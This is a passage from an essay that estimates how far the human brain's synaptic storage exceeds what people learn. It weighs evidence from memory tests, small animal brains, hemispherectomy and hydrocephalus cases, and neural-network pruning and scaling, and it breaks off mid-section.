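Zheng and Meister are sceptical of photographic memory. They argue that anyone who could memorise a page at a glance would win every memory championship, but the actual champions memorise at around 10 bits per second. They also discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. Even if he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have stored 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

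The most serious counterexample is a 1970 report of one person who could look at two patterns of 10,000 random dots on different days and fuse them into a three-dimensional image. The person viewed each pattern for two minutes, which implies a rate of roughly 100 bits per second. No one has published a supporting result since. For the claim to be true, a remembered image would have to enter the visual system at a very early stage, where signals from the two eyes first combine. Even a tenfold higher rate would remove only one of the four orders of magnitude.

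### What the tasks leave out

The count for a typist doesn't include what her brain does to keep her sitting upright, balance her head and breathe. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

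Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, has made a rough calculation of how much higher the rate might be. The calculation covers 14 groups of joints, assumes ten possible positions for each, and samples the posture ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This treats every posture as equally likely and independent of the one before, which is the same mistake as calculating a typist's rate from the number of keys. An elbow that is bent now will almost certainly still be bent a tenth of a second later, so the true figure for these joints at this precision must be well below 465. Measuring more joints, and measuring them more finely, would raise the figure.

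The objection is right about the information rate of behaviour, but it matters less for storage, because the brain uses most of this information and then discards it. Someone who stumbles needs to know exactly where her legs are only for half a second. She does have to store the skill of recovering, but that skill applies to thousands of different stumbles. Even if a person retained all 465 bits every second for 100 years, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^12 bits, less than 1/300 of the connectome's capacity. Sauerbrei himself accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, and called that part of the argument "pretty airtight".

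A different limitation also affects the conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all existing estimates come from people using a natural body and a natural output channel with a fixed task interface. The typist may notice that the manuscript is badly written, that the room is cold and that her colleague looks unhappy, but none of this counts because her task is to copy the text. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore describes how fast people can make the distinctions an experimenter asks for, and the total amount they notice could be higher.

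It is hard to tell from introspection how much higher. Sharpness and colour fall off steeply a few degrees from where the eye is pointing, but most people feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail because they can look at any part they wonder about. Zheng and Meister mention a party game in which guests close their eyes and try to describe the room they have just been looking at, usually badly.

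Memory tests that allow for incidental detail give a better idea of how much people keep. In *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details* (2008), Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, over about five and a half hours. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and had to pick the one they had seen before. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 88 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or position, such as a cabinet with its door open instead of closed.

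We can convert these scores into bits by assuming that each picture leaves a short code in memory, and that people make mistakes only when a new picture's code happens to match one of the 2,500 already stored. They then guess and are wrong half the time, so an 8 per cent error rate means that 16 per cent of new pictures match. That requires about 15,600 possible codes (2,500 / 0.16), or 14 bits per picture. Brady and colleagues included the tests of detail and estimated about 18 bits.

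People thus stored about 6 bits for each second they spent looking, or a little over 2 bits per second across the whole session. The "massive" capacity in the title is about 45,000 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes. It is impressive that participants remembered so many pictures in such detail without knowing which details would matter, yet the rate agrees well with Landauer's. The rate is a minimum, since participants may have stored details that weren't tested. But they took the test soon after viewing the pictures, and would presumably have forgotten some of them a year later.

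### Does the whole sensory stream train the brain?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has often argued that children learn from far more data than language models do. In one version, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and if each carries 10 bytes per second, the child has received about 10^15 bytes. A large language model trained on 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) has received about 2 × 10^13 bytes, a fiftieth as much. LeCun concludes that text alone doesn't provide enough information for human-level intelligence. His argument also suggests that a limit on human memory storage based on 10 conscious bits per second leaves out most of what people learn.

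The rate he assumes for the optic nerves is close to the maximum that follows from Zheng and Meister's figures, so the dispute is about what the brain does with the input. The brain can't store all of it, because two eyes at 100 million bits per second each, for 16 hours a day over 80 years, would deliver about 3 × 10^17 bits, or about 700 times the capacity of the connectome. If the brain kept just one bit in a thousand, the synapses would be nearly two-thirds full and the surplus capacity would disappear. The low estimates of what people know therefore depend on the claim that unconscious learning extracts only a minute fraction of the input.

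Zheng and Meister defend that claim with a well-known series of experiments in which researchers raised kittens among painted vertical black and white stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed somewhat. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw edges within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that learning this new range perfectly amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

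That formula measures how much more predictable each edge becomes once the kitten knows the range. Specifying the range itself takes more information. Recording its centre and width to the nearest degree would require log₂(180 × 180), or about 15 bits. The argument still holds, because 15 bits is very little to learn from months of visual experience.

Zheng and Meister argue that the kitten does not have to learn the range separately for every point in its field of vision. The statistics of natural images are translation-invariant, meaning about the same everywhere in the field. Edges in the bottom left corner are as likely to be vertical as edges in the top right, so one description serves for both. The nervous system takes advantage of this. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and cells of the same type form the same kinds of connection wherever they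 are. A change to a single gene can therefore alter the circuit in thousands of places at once. Convolutional networks, the kind of image-recognition system that LeCun pioneered, similarly apply one small set of learned weights across the whole picture.

The cortex may not be able to share what it learns so easily. Byrnes thinks that each of the hundreds of thousands of small columns in the primary visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately. The same few bits would then be stored in synapses hundreds of thousands of times, which would explain well why an area might have many more synapses than its information requires. But this explanation works only for areas that repeat one job many times, and visual cortex makes up just 18 per cent of the neocortex. If synapses are spread evenly across the neocortex, and duplication accounted for every surplus synapse in visual cortex, a ten-thousandfold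 surplus across the whole neocortex would fall only to about eight-thousandfold.

The kitten example also covers only the simplest kind of visual learning. The distribution of edges may take a few bits to describe, but people also learn what thousands of faces, animals, tools and handwritten letters look like, and how hundreds of voices sound. Translation invariance means that a person doesn't have to relearn a face for each part of the visual field, but they still have to learn the face, and much of this learning happens without deliberate effort to memorise. We therefore can't extrapolate from 15 bits for stripes to a total for everything people learn to recognise.

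Machines that perform such tasks give a rough idea of the total. Byrnes notes that AI systems already do at least a decent job of recognising speech, producing speech, dividing images into objects and controlling robots, and he believes each system could be compressed to less than a gigabyte. At that size, a person with ten or twenty such abilities would need no more than 10 or 20 gigabytes for them. The estimate has the same weakness as his use of GPT-3, since a machine that does a task decently may contain much less information about it than a person's brain does. Even so, perceptual knowledge would have to be hundreds of times larger than this estimate to take up a large part of the connectome.

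### How large is the surplus?

All of these estimates assume that long-term memories are stored in synapses. Cook (2026) questions this in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. Most spines in the hippocampus disappear and are replaced within about two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit flies trained as larvae still remember the lesson after metamorphosis takes apart the relevant synapses. He speculates that some memories are stored in the cell nucleus, in the machinery that controls which genes are active. If so, the synapses would hold even less of what people know, and their surplus capacity would be larger. Cook also infers from the small size of the lifetime store that the brain must interleave many memories in the same connections. That doesn't follow, because a small amount of information could just as well occupy a small fraction of the synapses.

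On the standard assumption, we can divide the brain's capacity by each estimate of how much information people hold. The first surplus column uses the 4.7 bits per synapse that microscope measurements suggest, and the second uses a more cautious one bit.

| Estimate of what a person holds | Bits | Surplus at 4.7 bits per synapse | Surplus at 1 bit per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, from memory tests | 10^9 | 470,000 | 100,000 |
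| Zheng and Meister, lifetime maximum plus genome | 4 × 10^10 | 12,000 | 2,500 |
| Byrnes, original estimate | 8 × 10^10 | 6,000 | 1,300 |
| Byrnes, after considering savants | 8 × 10^11 | 600 | 130 |

A defensible range for the surplus is therefore about a hundredfold to a few hundred thousandfold. Ten thousand is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but it is not a measurement, and an explanation that accounts for a factor of a few hundred might be enough. The top of the range is probably too high, because Landauer's figure includes only what tests can detect. The bottom relies on an allowance for savants that seems larger than the evidence requires. The surplus could be smaller still if the brain also stored information as wastefully as the simplest Hebbian models. In that case, 100 gigabytes of knowledge would leave a surplus of only about fourteenfold. There would be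 no surplus at all only if people learned far more from their senses, without noticing, than anyone has yet been able to show.

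## Can much smaller brains do comparable things?

If the human connectome is thousands of times larger than its contents require, much smaller brains should be able to do much of what human brains do. Many animals have far fewer neurons than people, and some people have much less brain tissue than usual because of disease, surgery or abnormal development.

### Flies, bees and crows

The fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons in what *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes as the most recent version of the map. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many. The number of synapses depends on what one counts. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* gives roughly 100 million, twice the figure in Scientific American. *Network Statistics* lists only 2.7 million connections, because it counts linked pairs of neurons and leaves out the weakest links. With this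 brain, a fly sees, hears, smells, walks, flies, navigates over distances, deals with other flies and forms long-term memories.

A fly may have a surplus too. Nobody seems to have measured the information rate of a whole fly, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates one part of it from recordings of tethered flies, which try to turn when the scene around them rotates. The force of their turning carries 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. A fly that stored information at that rate for two months would accumulate about 3 million bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 100 million synapses could hold 470 million bits, roughly 150 times as much.

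Including everything the genome could specify made little difference to the human calculation, but it cuts the fly's surplus to less than twofold. A fly's genome has roughly 140 million bases, which could specify 280 million bits. These figures are very rough, since a freely flying fly surely takes in more information, most of the genome probably has nothing to do with wiring the brain, and the 4.7-bit figure comes from rats. Still, a ten-thousandfold surplus may be found only in large brains.

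Honeybees have under a million neurons, according to Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, yet they can learn abstract rules. Giurfa and colleagues (2001), in *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect*, trained bees to enter a maze marked with one colour and then choose the arm with the same colour. The bees then matched striped patterns that were not used in training, and bees that had learned to match smells applied the rule to colours. Menzel (2012) presents honeybees as an exception to a common view that insects rely on fixed wiring because learning would take more neurons than they have.

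Bees can also count small numbers of objects, and this may take very little neural machinery. Lab Manager's *Bees Can Count with Small Number of Nerve Cells in Their Brains* reports on a team that simulated a circuit of a few nerve cells and gave it the view a bee has as it flies up to objects and inspects them one by one. The circuit estimated their number reliably, largely because of how the bee flies. Visiting objects in turn only requires the bee to notice each arrival and add one, whereas judging their number at a glance would require it to pick out objects of any size anywhere in view. The bee's neural software therefore needs less neural hardware but takes more time.

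Crows and parrots are a weaker case than their brain size suggests, because their small brains hold many neurons. Crows make tools, and a raven's brain weighs only about 14 grams, a hundredth of a human one, but birds pack their neurons unusually densely. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted about 2.2 billion neurons in a raven and 3.1 billion in a blue-and-yellow macaw. The macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium, the region that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, than a macaque monkey has in its cortex. Large animals can also have few neurons. University of Arizona's *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* mentions a giant sea slug that can weigh more than 12 pounds and has 18,000 neurons, far fewer than a fruit fly.

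Clever birds are therefore good evidence that a capable brain can be compact, but weaker evidence that it can have few neurons. The human cortex has about 13 times as many neurons as a raven's pallium. Ravens can't do everything people can, but even if they could, this difference would account for only a little over one of the four orders of magnitude.

### Does a larger brain do anything new?

In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven looked at what insects can do and asked what large brains are for. They argue that large animals have bigger brains partly because they need larger neurons for physical reasons, and partly because their brains repeat the same circuits more often. The repetition makes the senses more precise, adds detail to perception, allows more parallel processing and increases storage. Chittka and Niven doubt that it produces new kinds of behaviour,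 and suggest that the way a brain divides into modules and connects them may matter more. Chittka told Live Science that many bigger brains might be like bigger hard drives. According to the same article, whales have over 200 billion nerve cells, more than twice the human number.

Repeated circuits are not necessarily redundant. Zheng and Meister, who doubt that brains keep spare copies of neurons, note that many types of neuron in the fruit fly consist of just two cells, one on each side of the brain. In the primate retina, a single neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with very little overlap. The visual cortex has thousands of similar modules, as Chittka and Niven would expect, but each handles a different patch of the scene, so removing half of them would leave half the scene unseen.

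Chittka and Niven are less convincing when they play down differences in kind, because enough extra storage can make new behaviour possible. An English speaker knows tens of thousands of words, and an animal with room for fifty could hold only a very limited conversation, however well organised its modules were. It is also unclear how similar the tasks are. A bee in the matching experiment has to remember one colour for a few seconds and compare it with the next. A person can also explain the rule, teach it to someone else and invent an exception to it.

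Insects are most useful as evidence of how much circuitry a particular task needs, which is often surprisingly little. They are much less useful for estimating how much memory a person needs, because no bee has to store anything close to what a person learns in a lifetime.

### Brain volume and test scores

People with bigger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, which we might not expect if people had far more brain than they needed. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. This means that about 6 per cent of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation) goes with differences in volume. Many other reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies gave correlations between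 0.10 and 0.37. Selective reporting probably inflated the results somewhat. The first study to use brain scans reported 0.51, and estimates have tended to fall since.

A single large sample avoids combining very different studies. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) analysed data from people aged 44 to 81, of whom 18,426 had a brain scan and at least one test score. They estimate the correlation between brain volume and general intelligence at 0.276, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.252 to 0.300. One standard deviation of brain volume in their sample is a little under 10 per cent of the average, so a person whose brain is 10 per cent larger than average would score about 4 IQ points higher, on average.

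Brain volume can't be all that matters, though. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. If volume had the same effect between the sexes as it does within them, men would score nearly 6 points higher, but average scores differ little or not at all. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of brain structure and connectivity compensate for the difference in volume.

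The correlation is some evidence that extra brain tissue is useful, but it is little evidence for or against a ten-thousandfold surplus of storage. Healthy adults' brains differ in volume by only tens of per cent, so comparing them can't show how a brain a hundredth of the size would perform. Cox and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether a larger brain has more neurons. And good health in childhood might increase both brain size and test scores without one causing the other.

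Some researchers think larger brains contain a reserve that protects people against decline in old age. In the UK data, a combination of brain measurements explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in general intelligence among older participants and 5.4 per cent among the middle-aged. That fits the idea of a reserve that matters only once tissue starts to deteriorate, though the scans may also be detecting the damage of ageing itself. A reserve would explain only a small part of the surplus, because a person who could lose half of her synapses without noticing would need only twice the minimum number, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude more.

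### Living with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy in children. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed up patients of one American hospital an average of 5.4 years after the operation. The outcome depended mostly on the disease. Average IQ was 72.8 in 37 children with Rasmussen syndrome, in which one hemisphere becomes chronically inflamed, 78.3 in seven with strokes or malformed blood vessels, and 37.0 in 27 whose cortex had developed abnormally. Among the 53 children tested both before and after surgery, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34, fell by at least 15 in 11 and rose by at least 15 in eight.

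We can't conclude that half the cortex makes little difference, because by the time of the operation the diseased hemisphere was probably contributing little, and its seizures may have been disrupting the healthy one. A comparison with healthy children, who average 100, is more informative. Even the two groups that did best averaged more than 20 points lower, though some of that gap must be due to years of epilepsy and medication rather than missing tissue. The two halves also aren't interchangeable. In the Rasmussen group, scores for understanding words averaged 66 after surgery on the left side and 89 after surgery on the right, and the left-side patients were already worse at language before surgery.

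Results in a larger and more recent group were less encouraging. In *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort*, Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues studied 296 children who had the operation between 2000 and 2016. Only 11 per cent scored in the normal range, above 85, and 51 per cent were severely impaired, scoring below 55. The researchers could not compare these scores with results before surgery. Children with visible abnormalities in the remaining hemisphere tended to do worse, so the outcome depends on that hemisphere's health as well as on the loss of the other.

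Some people do very well with only one working hemisphere. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* describes three adults without a working right hemisphere whose average IQ was 93.7, compared with 98.8 for four healthy adults. Two of the 23 patients in *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* finished university, though six had severe impairments. Some people lack a working hemisphere from birth, and *Hemihydranencephaly* finds that thinking is relatively well preserved in most published cases of this condition.

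Small samples like these may over-represent people with good outcomes, because researchers can test only those able to take part. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* began with 34 people who had had the operation, but excluded nine who could not complete the scans. Mild deficits can also escape notice. The surgical series with the two graduates had no formal developmental scores, so it could report who went to an ordinary school but not how much harder schoolwork had become.

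Specific tests do reveal losses. Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* reports an experiment with 40 people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. They briefly saw two words, such as "soap" and "soup", or two faces, and had to say whether they were the same. They were right more than 80 per cent of the time, less than 10 percentage points below healthy participants. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the loss is larger than it first appears. If the healthy group scored 90 per cent and the patients 80, the patients would have lost a quarter of the healthy group's margin above chance.

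The researchers suggest that "neural crowding" may be responsible. Reading normally relies more on the left hemisphere and face recognition on the right, so with only one hemisphere, the two abilities compete for the same cortex. This is hard to explain as a shortage of storage, because if the connectome could hold ten thousand times what a person knows, half of it could still hold five thousand times as much. Crowding makes more sense as a shortage of processing capacity, because the same neurons cannot easily specialise in both letters and faces.

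Even if losing a hemisphere had no effect at all, it would establish only a twofold surplus.

### Missing cerebellums and flattened cortex

Losing the cerebellum means losing far more neurons, because it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion. Very few people are known to have grown up without one. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness and difficulty walking steadily. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven, and as an adult she had a mild intellectual impairment and moderate problems with movement.

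A person can evidently live a fairly independent life with a fifth of the usual number of neurons, but she may have more than a fifth of the usual storage. Almost all neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells with only about four inputs each, whereas a neuron in the cortex has thousands, so her share of the usual synapses is much larger than her share of the neurons. A short clinical report may also miss problems with planning, memory or social judgement that detailed testing would reveal.

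The most dramatic claims concern hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up in the brain's internal cavities and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* (Lewin, 1980) describes a student studied by the British paediatrician John Lorber. The student had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Normally about 4.5 centimetres of tissue separate the cavities from the surface of the brain, but Lorber said this student had only a millimetre or so. Lorber did not know whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150, but thought it was nowhere near the usual 1.5 kilograms.

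Other specialists objected that such scans are hard to interpret and may show much less tissue than is present. Thickness is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because even in a healthy brain the cortex is only a few millimetres thick, and most of the 4.5 centimetres is wiring and deeper structures. Pressure that builds up slowly can flatten and stretch this tissue without destroying all of it. A thin layer around the inside of the skull might therefore contain a good share of the normal number of cortical neurons, though nobody counted them.

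A later case is better documented medically, but its outcome is less striking. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet et al., 2007) describes a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose brain had enormous fluid-filled cavities. He coped well with an abnormal brain, but his IQ was 75, so we can't assume the condition did him no harm.

If Lorber's lowest guess was right and the student managed with a thirtieth of a normal brain, that would be evidence for a surplus of about thirtyfold, or 1.5 of the four orders of magnitude. The scans are too uncertain to support even that. The case also could not rule out a larger surplus, because the student's synapses, if reduced in proportion, could still hold about 400 times the lifetime maximum that Zheng and Meister calculated.

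### What small model circuits leave out

Computer models can perform some perceptual tasks with much smaller networks. Zheng and Meister mention a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple perceptual decisions and reproduces many features of how macaque monkeys perform. The visual cortex has about 200,000 neurons per square millimetre, enough for about a hundred such circuits. Their other main example is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It reduced an image of 1.2 million bits to a choice worth about 10 bits, using 650,000 units, equivalent to the neurons in about three square millimetres of cortex. Neither model was designed to minimise the number of units.

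AlexNet's unit count understates how large it would be in a brain. As a convolutional network, it reuses its weights across the image, so its roughly 60 million weights serve as about 700 million connections. A brain that could not share weights would need a separate synapse for each connection. Those 700 million synapses would still be less than a hundred-thousandth of the human connectome.

By the same reasoning, the prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. But Zheng and Meister also propose that it may contain thousands of small modules, each for one of the brief tasks that people switch between all day. If there were 5,000 of these tasks and each needed its own circuit, the prefrontal cortex's billion neurons would provide 200,000 per task. That is slightly more than a fly has for everything it does, so the total would seem less excessive. The proposal is speculative, though,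 and the tasks probably need fewer neurons than this because many can share circuits. Reading a road sign and reading a jar label, for example, surely use most of the same ones.

Adding up isolated circuits could also understate how many neurons cognition needs. The 2,000-neuron model receives evidence about options that its designer has already chosen. A driver at a junction must first work out what the options are and what in view is relevant to them, then send the decision to the right muscles. Separate circuits also need neurons to switch between them and route signals. Without knowing how many, we can't treat the difference in size between a model circuit and the prefrontal cortex as a surplus.

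The models also start with advantages that a child doesn't have. The decision circuit's designer chose its connections to suit one task, and AlexNet learned from about a million photographs that people had labelled. A baby's brain has to learn whichever language the people around it speak, and later skills that nobody had thought of when it was born. Learning a skill may therefore require a much larger network than performing it.

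## Would a surplus of synapses help a brain to learn?

Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 40,000 for each second of an eighty-year life. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, made a similar comparison in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), using fixations, the moments between eye movements when the gaze rests on one spot. People make perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, which leaves 10,000 synapses for each. If learners do best with many more connections than they need to store what they finally know, much of the surplus might help the brain learn.

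### Why statisticians advised against it

Suppose we measure a plant's height on ten days and want a curve that predicts its height on other days. A straight line has only two parameters, so it can't follow every error in the measurements. A curve with ten parameters can pass through all ten points, but it then fits the measurement errors as well as the growth. It may swing wildly between the points and so predict the height on other days very badly. To avoid this problem, called overfitting, statisticians recommended using fewer parameters than data points or, in Hinton's version of the rule, fewer parameters than bits in the data.

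Large neural networks break this rule and still predict well. As a network grows, its error on new examples often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak comes at about the size where the network can only just fit all its training examples. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), overfitting is worst at this size but can become benign in larger networks, which fit the training data perfectly and are still right almost everywhere else. The usual explanation is that very few settings of the weights fit the data at the peak, and those few produce an irregular function. A larger network has many settings that fit, and training tends to find one that produces a smooth function.

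*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces double descent and benign overfitting with simple linear models. These effects are therefore not unique to deep networks, and brains might benefit from them if their learning rules also favour simple solutions.

Hinton tried the brain's ratio on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. His network had about half a billion weights, or roughly 10,000 per image. It could have memorised random labels for the images, yet it learned to recognise digits. Hinton thinks this is because it soon made no errors on the training images and stopped learning before it could overfit.

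Hinton's experiment shows that a huge surplus of connections need not do harm, but it doesn't show that the surplus helps. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues published a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights that read the same kind of digits with about 99 per cent accuracy. Hinton's network had some 8,000 times as many weights, a ratio close to the estimated human surplus, but a well-designed network could both learn and perform the task without the extra ones.

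The brain is over-parameterised, and so breaks the old rule, only if it learns from a tiny part of what its senses deliver. During a quarter-second fixation, each optic nerve can deliver up to 25 million bits, far more than the 10,000 synapses available. But if only the 10 bits per second of behaviour count as data, there are 4,000 synapses for every bit.

### How much experience does a larger network save?

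Researchers who train language models have measured how far size can make up for a shortage of data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the standard formula, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other quantities are constants, including E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

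If a model's size term and data term are equal, even an infinitely large network could only remove the size term, which would let the data term double without raising the loss. With the Chinchilla study's estimate of 0.28 for β, the network would then need about a twelfth of the data (2^(1/0.28) ≈ 12). With the study's estimate of 0.34 for α, a network ten times larger would need about a fifth of the data, one a hundred times larger an eighth, and one ten thousand times larger an eleventh.

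An eightfold saving could be valuable to an animal, which might learn in two years what would otherwise take sixteen. But if brains followed this formula, a hundredfold surplus would provide most of the benefit, and a further hundredfold increase would add very little.

The formula also assumes that every token is new, but people have limited experience and can go over it repeatedly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies a similar situation by limiting models to 200 million tokens, roughly the amount of language in 16,000 hours of speech. The usual methods failed to prevent overfitting. The largest models did best with a weight decay, a constant pull on every weight towards zero, 30 times stronger than usual. The best recipe combined larger models with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. The baseline would have needed about five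 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited computing power.

Some of the improvement didn't depend on size. A model with 300 million parameters reached a lower loss when it learned from the outputs of another model of the same size. A brain might therefore gain as much from a better way of reusing its experience as from more synapses.

### Shrinking a network after it has learned

If a network needs its extra connections only while learning, we should be able to remove them afterwards. Pruning deletes the weakest connections of a trained network and usually trains the rest a little further. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han et al., 2015) reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. It also reduced another image-recognition network to a thirteenth of its size.

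Such small networks can be hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2019), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned trained networks, reset the surviving weights to their original random values and trained them again. These subnetworks, often 10 to 20 per cent of the original size, learned as well as the full networks. The same subnetworks did worse when they were given new random starting weights. Frankle and Carbin suggested that each possible subnetwork is like a lottery ticket, and that a large network contains so many that at least one is likely to have lucky starting weights.

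In later experiments on larger networks, however, the surviving weights usually had to restart from values they had reached early in training, so the winning tickets were not fully present at the start. The usual way to find a ticket also requires training the large network first.

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a distilled network one-eighth the size of an ensemble kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

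These reductions of about fivefold to thirteenfold would explain roughly one of the four orders of magnitude in the brain's surplus. Han and colleagues later achieved a 49-fold reduction in storage, but partly by using fewer bits for each weight. They started from 32 bits, whereas the brain's estimated capacity is only 4.7 bits per synapse.

Compression factors are an imperfect guide because they depend on how oversized the original network was. Hinton's half-billion-weight network could presumably be compressed by a factor of thousands. A connection that can be deleted also isn't always spare storage. Ingrosso (2020), in *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses*, found that even the best arrangement of weights in a model neuron leaves a fraction of its synapses silent. Deleting those synapses wouldn't affect what the neuron had learned, even though the neuron was storing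 as much as it could.

### The synapses that children lose

Children's brains also grow more connections than they keep. Synaptic density in the frontal cortex peaks at about 50 per cent above the adult average, so about a third of the peak density is later lost. Petanjek and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, found a larger excess in one part of the frontal cortex, where spine density in childhood was two to three times the adult level and continued to decline into the third decade of life.

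Losing the extra connections of childhood looks rather like pruning a trained network, but it can't explain the ten-thousandfold surplus, which is based on the number of synapses in adults. Counting synapses at their childhood peak would make the surplus up to three times larger.

The small size of the reduction is also evidence against a simple version of the learning hypothesis. If people needed nearly all their synapses only to acquire knowledge, we might expect the brain to remove far more of them once most learning was over. But adults continue to learn, and the brain may have no safe way to identify connections it will never need again.

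### Room for ideas that turn out wrong

Byrnes's 2024 correction to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a more specific reason why a learner might need spare capacity. He suggests that only a small part of the cortex's capacity holds the model of the world that a person believes and acts on, and that the rest tracks a huge number of other hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case enough evidence gradually builds up for one to be taken seriously.

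A child who hears the word "dog" might think it means one particular animal, anything with four legs, or anything furry. Each new use of the word makes some of these meanings more likely and others less likely. Once the child has identified the right meaning, they no longer need the others. Byrnes thinks this is why training a large network and then compressing it works better than training a small one, which has no room for hypotheses that look unpromising at first.

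His idea is consistent with people's low rate of learning, because one overheard sentence can change the likelihood of thousands of hypotheses. But to fill the surplus, the brain would need to devote about 10,000 bits of capacity to undecided or rejected ideas for every bit it accepts. Pruning and distillation suggest a ratio closer to ten to one in artificial networks, and nobody has measured the ratio in a brain.

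### A life too short to fill the brain

Perhaps people could fill their brains' capacity if they lived long enough. Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that under Chinchilla scaling, a human-sized brain should get "many millions of years of education". The Chinchilla study recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Treating each synapse as a parameter gives 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 18 million years to hear at ordinary speaking speed.

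Animals can't extend their learning as far as AI systems can, because an animal might die first. If an animal has a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months, only one in 1,024 will survive a childhood of 30 months. An AI developer pays roughly ten times as much for ten times as much training. Shulman concludes that animals are systematically under-trained compared with AI systems.

Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is the main explanation. People often reach a plateau in a skill, which would be odd if they were so short of training, and the cortex may learn too differently from a language model for the same formula to apply. A commenter in *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* adds that we would need to convert neurons into parameters and years of life into training data, and doubts that anyone could do either to within a factor of ten. The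 commenter also notes that the Chinchilla study is about how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. A network with too many parameters by that standard may still learn more from the same data than a smaller one.

Shulman's argument could explain why a large brain stays mostly empty, but not why it became so large. If lifespan limits experience, enlarging the brain is one of the remaining ways to learn more. But by the Chinchilla formula, the benefit would have become very small long before the surplus became ten-thousandfold.

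The argument does suggest another reading of a comparison Hinton made in a television interview, quoted in Digital Scholarship. The biggest chatbots then had about a trillion connections, a hundredth as many as the brain, but held far more knowledge than any person. Hinton took this as a sign that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But they had also been trained on far more text than any person could read. Hearing even 10 trillion tokens at the speed of speech would take about 90,000 years. How much knowledge a network holds per connection depends on how much it has had the chance to learn, as well as on how well it learns.

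### When extra synapses make learning worse

In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, Raman and O'Leary (2018; final version Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary, 2019) simulated what happens when a circuit has more synapses than its task requires. A "teacher" network with fixed random weights defined the task, and "student" networks had to learn to reproduce its outputs. The smallest student had the same structure as the teacher, so it could in principle learn the task perfectly. Larger students had redundant neurons in their middle layers, but all the students started with the same error.

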